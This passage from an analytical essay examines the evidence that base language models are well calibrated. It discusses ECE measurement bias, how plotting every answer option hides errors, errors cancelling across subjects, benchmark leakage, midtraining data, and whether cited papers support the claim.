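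But the large models Kadavath and colleagues tested were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were lettered, and accuracy didn't fall with model size in this format.

The lettered format may explain the good result. Questions with lettered options most resemble the exams in the training text, and people who write answer keys usually know about the misconception. The options also show the model the true answer, which it might rarely produce unprompted. If so, the relevant training text is exam questions, and the lettered version of TruthfulQA resembles it after all.

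This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. It would be stronger if measurements of semantic confidence showed that base models were overconfident on the same questions in open form, where the context looks more like an ordinary conversation. The closest existing evidence is from SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for older OpenAI models. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration on it, so choosing questions that are hard for one developer's models need not make another developer's models badly calibrated. However, SimpleQA questions are obscure and don't necessarily invite a popular false answer.

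### Can the exceptions be identified in advance?

If every task on which a model is badly calibrated counts as outside the training distribution, no result could contradict the argument from local loss optimality. Testing the argument requires a way to decide which tasks are inside the distribution before measuring calibration.

The adapter test of Nakkiran and colleagues can check in advance whether a model can predict its own answer, but it can't identify the failures in this section. When the answer is one token, the model's next-token distribution is already its distribution over answers, so the adapter's task is easy. If calibration required only that the model can predict its own answer, base models should be calibrated on the "none of the above", marble and income tasks. Only the other condition, that the test resembles the training text, can explain these failures, and Nakkiran and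 colleagues give no measure of resemblance.

How well the excuse works varies by task.

| Task | How the training text may differ | Could one have predicted the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the above" | The option is right less often than on the test | Yes, from counts of exam questions |
| Stated chances | Writers don't report outcomes in proportion to their chances | Yes, from counts of reported draws |
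| Facts about individuals | Few survey records come with a lettered question and an answer | A failure, but not its direction |
| Judging one's own answers without examples from the task | Nothing shows how often the answers are right | Yes, from the prompt alone |

Most multiple-choice questions in the training text probably have an answer that a well-informed person could give with certainty. A model that treated census questions about individuals the same way would be overconfident. Many base models instead gave probabilities close to 50%, so a lack of similar training text makes the failure possible but doesn't explain it.

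The "none of the above" result is the best candidate for a real contradiction, because exam questions are common on the web, the answer is a single letter, and the solved examples show how often the option is right. A search of an open corpus could settle the matter. Lovering and colleagues searched one with three trillion tokens to count how often numbers occur, and a similar search could find exam questions that include "none of the above", along with their answer keys. If the option is right on 5% of them, a base model trained on that corpus should give it a probability of about 5% on average without solved examples. If the option is right on a quarter of them and the model still gives it a much lower probability, the model is miscalibrated on a common kind of training text, and the argument is wrong about a correction that should have been easy to learn.

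## How strong is the evidence that base models are well calibrated?

There is good evidence that many base models are roughly calibrated on the tests researchers usually give them. The evidence is much weaker that they are calibrated within individual subjects, or that plain next-token training causes their calibration. Diagrams that include every answer option can make errors look smaller, most tests are too small to reveal an error of a few points, and some often-cited papers tested other kinds of models.

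### Diagrams that include every option

Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 90% on every four-option question and is right 80% of the time. The other three options share the remaining 10%, but the correct answer is among them 20% of the time.

| Option | Probability | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top option | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Each of the other three | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.033 |

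The calibration error is 0.10 if we count only the top option, and (0.10 + 3 × 0.033)/4 = 0.05 if we average over all four. The probabilities must add up to one, so if the top option is too high by g, the others are too low by a total of g. If each of the others is too low, the average gap over K options is 2g/K. On a ten-option test, the same overconfidence would produce an average gap of only 0.02.

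Kadavath and colleagues used all the options in their diagrams but only the top option in their ECE values, so the two cover different sets of predictions. Their claim of good calibration on MMLU, TruthfulQA, QuALITY and LogiQA is based on the diagrams, while the improvement with model size on BIG-bench also appears in the stricter ECE values. In the example above, only a quarter of the probabilities belong to top options, so seven or eight of ten equally filled bins would contain only the other options, whose points lie within 0.033 of the diagonal.

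OpenAI also used all four options in its GPT-4 plots. Base GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly with five examples in the prompt. If it had been completely certain of every answer, its calibration error would have been 0.136 on its top options but only 0.068 averaged over all options. A low average error would therefore be weak evidence that a model this accurate is well calibrated.

The plots are more informative than such an average. Only one option can have a probability above 50%, so every point in the right half of the plot describes top options alone. If a model were right on only 80% of the answers to which it assigned a probability of 90%, its point there would be clearly below the diagonal. The base model's points stay close to the diagonal, so the use of all four options can't explain OpenAI's result.

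### Chance in small tests

Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero, because the share of right answers in each bin varies by chance. If a bin has n questions and each answer has a probability p of being right, the standard deviation of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and its average distance from p is about 0.8 times that. For 100 questions at 70% confidence, the average distance is 0.8 × 0.046 = 0.037. For ten bins of 100 questions each, with confidence spread evenly from 25% to 100%, the expected ECE is about 0.03.

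The same calculation gives these values for other test sizes, always with ten equally filled bins:

| Questions in the test | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 100 (the smallest MMLU subjects) | 0.11 |
| 250 (an average MMLU subject) | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 14,079 (the whole MMLU test set) | 0.009 |

The values are lower for a model that is nearly certain of most of its answers, since those answers vary less.

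Roelofs, Cain and colleagues demonstrated this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They drew samples of 200 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model, sorted them into 15 bins of equal width, and repeated this a million times. The measured errors were consistently large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and using bins with equal numbers of predictions reduced it.

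This bias makes base models look worse calibrated than they are. An ECE of 0.04 on a few hundred questions is compatible with perfect calibration, so small tests with such results aren't evidence against good calibration, though they can't establish it very precisely either. On a 1,000-question test, a model that is 3 percentage points overconfident in every bin has an expected ECE of about 0.042, compared with 0.034 for a perfectly calibrated model. Chance typically moves the ECE by about 0.008 between tests of this size, so one test is hardly enough to distinguish the two models. For the same reason, a model with an ECE of 0.03 isn't clearly better calibrated than one with 0.04.

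On very large tests, a binned ECE tends to be too low rather than too high, because chance adds almost nothing to it but errors within a bin can still cancel. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias from chance by fitting a correction to the probabilities and measuring how much it helps on new data. A poor correction can only lower this estimate, so a clearly positive result is good evidence of miscalibration.

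### Errors that cancel across subjects

A low ECE on a whole test doesn't imply a low ECE on each subject. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model is 8 points overconfident or 8 points underconfident in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If the subjects are equally large and have similar confidence levels, the errors will mostly cancel, leaving a combined error of about 0.8 × 8/√57, or less than one point.

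Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, tested LLaMA-65B, an open base model from Meta, on MMLU. They found it well calibrated on the test as a whole, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on most individual subjects. They conclude that overconfidence in some subjects hides underconfidence in others.

Their comparison doesn't establish this, because a perfectly calibrated model would give the same result. By the calculation above, chance produces an ECE of about 0.07 on an average MMLU subject but only 0.009 on the whole test. Also, if the bins have the same limits throughout, the combined ECE can't exceed the size-weighted average of the subjects' ECEs, so it will be lower than the ECE of most subjects unless the subjects are unusually uneven.

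The same problem affects an example in which Li and colleagues combine five subjects. The combined ECE is 0.02, and the worst subject, virology, has an error 250% higher, or about 0.07. Dividing a test into five equal parts multiplies the ECE that comes from chance by √5, or about 2.2, in each part. If the combined ECE of 0.02 were due entirely to chance, the ECE would be about 0.045 in a typical subject and higher in the worst of five, which would leave only a small part of virology's 0.07 unexplained.

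Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make their MMLU curves jagged, and report that the finding also holds on XNLI, which has larger samples and tests whether one sentence follows from another. But they ran XNLI only on Google's PaLM 2 Large, so this result doesn't show how much cancellation there is in LLaMA.

They also trained a second model to correct the first model's confidence, given 20 unlabeled questions from a subject or mixture of subjects. For PaLM 2 Large on MMLU, calibration error was 16% lower with this method than with a single correction for all subjects. Such a method can help only if errors differ between subjects in a consistent way. But chance errors would also be consistent if the correct curves used in training and testing were computed partly from the same questions.

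The clearest evidence that calibration really differs between subjects still comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who found large gaps between GPT-3's confidence and its accuracy when the prompt contained no examples. On elementary mathematics, the root-mean-square calibration error was 19.4%. However, GPT-3 is an old model, and its average calibration was also poor.

Researchers could measure how much calibration varies between subjects in newer models by subtracting accuracy from average confidence in each subject, which requires no bins. With 100 questions per subject, chance alone gives these differences a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the observed standard deviation were 8 points, removing the chance variation would leave about √(8² − 4.5²) = 6.6 points.

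Subjects are also only one way to divide the questions. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) looks for regions of over- and underconfidence without fixing the groups in advance. Two regions can have the same accuracy while the model is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, so a search for low accuracy would not distinguish them.

### Examples from the test and the choice of format

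Kadavath and colleagues took their solved examples from the test itself, but this probably made little difference on multiple-choice questions, where calibration was typically good even without examples.

The choice of examples matters more for P(True), because they also show how often proposed answers are right. If 30% are right, 20 examples estimate this share to within about √(0.3 × 0.7/20) = 10 percentage points. A user with a new kind of question has no examples unless someone grades some answers, so the good calibration of P(True) applies to tasks for which graded answers already exist.

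Kadavath and colleagues tried several multiple-choice formats before settling on one, which could have made calibration look better than it is. Suppose five formats all have a true ECE of 0.05, and chance moves each measurement by about 0.01. The lowest of the five measurements will be about 0.038 on average, so choosing the format with the lowest score would understate the ECE by about 0.012. The effect would be smaller on larger tests.

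Calibration also really differs between formats, and Kadavath and colleagues claim good calibration only for questions in the right format, which is a weaker claim than that a base model is calibrated however the question is asked. Later studies used similar lettered prompts on other models and mostly found small errors, which a lucky choice of format can't explain. For P(True), Kadavath and colleagues say they used the first prompt they tried and did not optimise it, so a better prompt might improve its poor calibration.

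### Questions in the training data

A model that has memorised test questions can look much better calibrated on them than it is on new questions. Similarly, the image models studied by Carrell and colleagues looked much better calibrated on their training images than on new ones.

Suppose a model has an ECE of 0.10 on new questions and 0 on memorised ones. If 20% of a test has leaked into its training data, its ECE on the test is at most 0.08. To bring the ECE down to 0.02 by dilution alone, the model would have to have memorised 80% of the questions.

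A smaller leak can distort measured calibration more if a model gets memorised questions right without being certain of them. Suppose a model is 80% confident in every answer, and gets all of the leaked questions and 73% of the new ones right. If a quarter of the test has leaked, its overall accuracy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.73 ≈ 80%. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, although it is 7 points overconfident on new questions.

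Such leaks do happen. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results. BIG-bench is also the main source of questions for Kadavath and colleagues, though a leak into GPT-4's data isn't direct evidence about Anthropic's models.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised MMLU questions by comparing the probability it gave to the questions' text with its accuracy. GPT-3 should give a memorised question a high probability and answer it correctly. Across subjects, the correlation was −0.43 without examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. This makes widespread memorisation unlikely, but averaging over whole subjects could hide a few memorised questions in each. The result also covers only GPT-3, which is older than MMLU, and later models may have been trained on copies of the benchmark with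 its answers.

Some of the evidence is less exposed to this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration on SimpleQA, which is newer than some of the models they tested, such as Mistral 7B. The training data for these older models could have included the underlying facts, but not the benchmark. The evidence from another of their test sets, OpenMathInstruct-2, is more doubtful because its creators published it as training data.

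### Private models

The best-known results on multiple-choice questions come from Gopher, four Anthropic models and GPT-4. None of these six base models is public, and the companies that built them also ran the tests. Nobody else can repeat the tests with other questions or check whether the training data contained the test questions.

Tests on open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models found small calibration errors on multiple-choice questions, which largely removes this objection for that format. The objection remains serious for P(True), because no test on open models reproduced the conditions under which Anthropic got good results.

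### What recent base models have read

Recent base models are trained on more than ordinary text, although the term "base model" suggests otherwise. OpenAI deliberately included part of the GSM8K training set, which consists of grade-school math problems with solutions, in GPT-4's base training. Olmo 3's midtraining included material meant to improve question answering.

This late material can be influential even when there is little of it. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total. If 0.1% of the earlier 5.9 trillion tokens and 20% of the midtraining tokens resembled exam questions, the model would have trained on about 6 billion exam-like tokens in the first stage and 20 billion in midtraining.

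Training in this stage normally still minimizes log loss, so the argument from local loss optimality still applies. It may apply better here, because exam questions make up more of the training text. Good calibration on exams would then come partly from question-and-answer data that developers added deliberately. The data added in this stage could also harm calibration, as training on the answer letters of an easy task did for Llama 7B.

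Late training probably doesn't fully explain good calibration, since the finding goes back to Gopher in 2021, before developers routinely added so much of this material. Olmo 3 allows a direct test because its developers released checkpoints from before and after midtraining. One could give both versions the same questions, with solved examples so that the earlier version can also follow the format. If only the later version were calibrated, the usual description of calibration as a by-product of ordinary next-token prediction would be wrong.

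### What the cited papers tested

Some papers support the claim that base models are calibrated by citing evidence from other kinds of models. Nakkiran and colleagues write that there is strong evidence that base models are calibrated on next tokens, and one of the three sources they cite is *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* by Desai and Durrett (2020). That paper tested BERT and RoBERTa, two 110-million-parameter models trained to fill in hidden words. Desai and Durrett first trained them further as classifiers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, recognise paraphrases, and choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The paper uses "out-of-the-box" to mean that nobody corrected the probabilities after this further training.

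They tested each classifier on new examples from its training dataset and on a different dataset for the same kind of task. The table gives the ECE.

| Task | BERT, same dataset | BERT, different dataset | RoBERTa, same dataset | RoBERTa, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| Paraphrases | 0.027 | 0.085 | 0.023 | 0.096 |
| Continuations | 0.025 | 0.126 | 0.018 | 0.119 |

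These results fit the argument from local loss optimality. The classifiers were trained with log loss, and they were well calibrated on the kind of data they had trained on and less well calibrated on other data. But they didn't predict next tokens, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. Kadavath and colleagues cite the same paper for nearly the opposite point, that earlier work typically had to adjust a model's predictions to calibrate them well. The paper gives some support to both readings, since fitting a temperature reduced most of the calibration errors on the original datasets to below 0.01.

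Kadavath and colleagues cite *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, by Guo and colleagues, for the claim that language models can produce well-calibrated token probabilities on text like their training data. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that large neural networks are often miscalibrated. The second citation fits the paper better, because Guo and colleagues mainly studied image and document classifiers and found that modern ones were overconfident.

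Nakkiran and colleagues also cite the GPT-4 report as evidence of next-token calibration. This is accurate for exam questions, where the next token is the answer, but the report's plots don't show whether GPT-4 is calibrated on the next word of a news article.

The measurements on Pythia, including the tiny reductions in log loss from recalibration, test the claim about ordinary text directly, so it doesn't depend on these citations. But direct measurements are far fewer than the confident wording in later papers suggests. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* calls meaningful calibration in base models a "recurring finding" and gives three examples. It describes two of them as findings about how fine-tuning or preference training affects calibration, and only the third, by Nakkiran and colleagues, directly reports good calibration in base models.

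### Agreement between models and a theory that predicted it

Defenders of the claim can reply that many model families give the same result, and that a theory predicted when it would hold. The free-form tests by Nakkiran and colleagues avoid several of the problems above. They count only the model's most common answer, so other options can't lower the average error, and they use open models from several developers.

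However, the 28 base models provide less evidence than 28 independent models would. They learned from overlapping web text and answered the same four sets of questions, so they could all share the same flaw. If the results of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula for correlated measurements implies that 28 models give as much information about the average as 28/(1 + 27 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent ones. Nobody knows the actual correlation, but adding a 29th model to the same test would add very little information.

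Agreement between different methods is more convincing. The probabilities given to answer letters on exams, the share of samples that give each answer on trivia questions, and corrections to next-token probabilities on ordinary text all point to small calibration errors, and these methods have different weaknesses. For example, neither leaked exam questions nor a well-chosen prompt format can explain the result on ordinary text.

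The theory adds some support, but some of its predictions were riskier than others. It predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. For reinforcement learning and chain of thought, it predicts only that calibration may fail, so good calibration there would not have refuted it. The GPT-4 plots had also already shown the effect of post-training two years earlier. The main test was therefore whether base models would be calibrated on direct answers, including full sentences with many possible wordings. Nearly all of them were, which is a success for the theory, although two of its three steps are still conjectures.

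Neither reply addresses the possibility that calibration errors cancel across subjects. Every model could be overconfident on the same topics and underconfident on others, and the models would still agree on the dataset as a whole. The theory doesn't rule this out either, because it requires a separate assumption for each set of questions.
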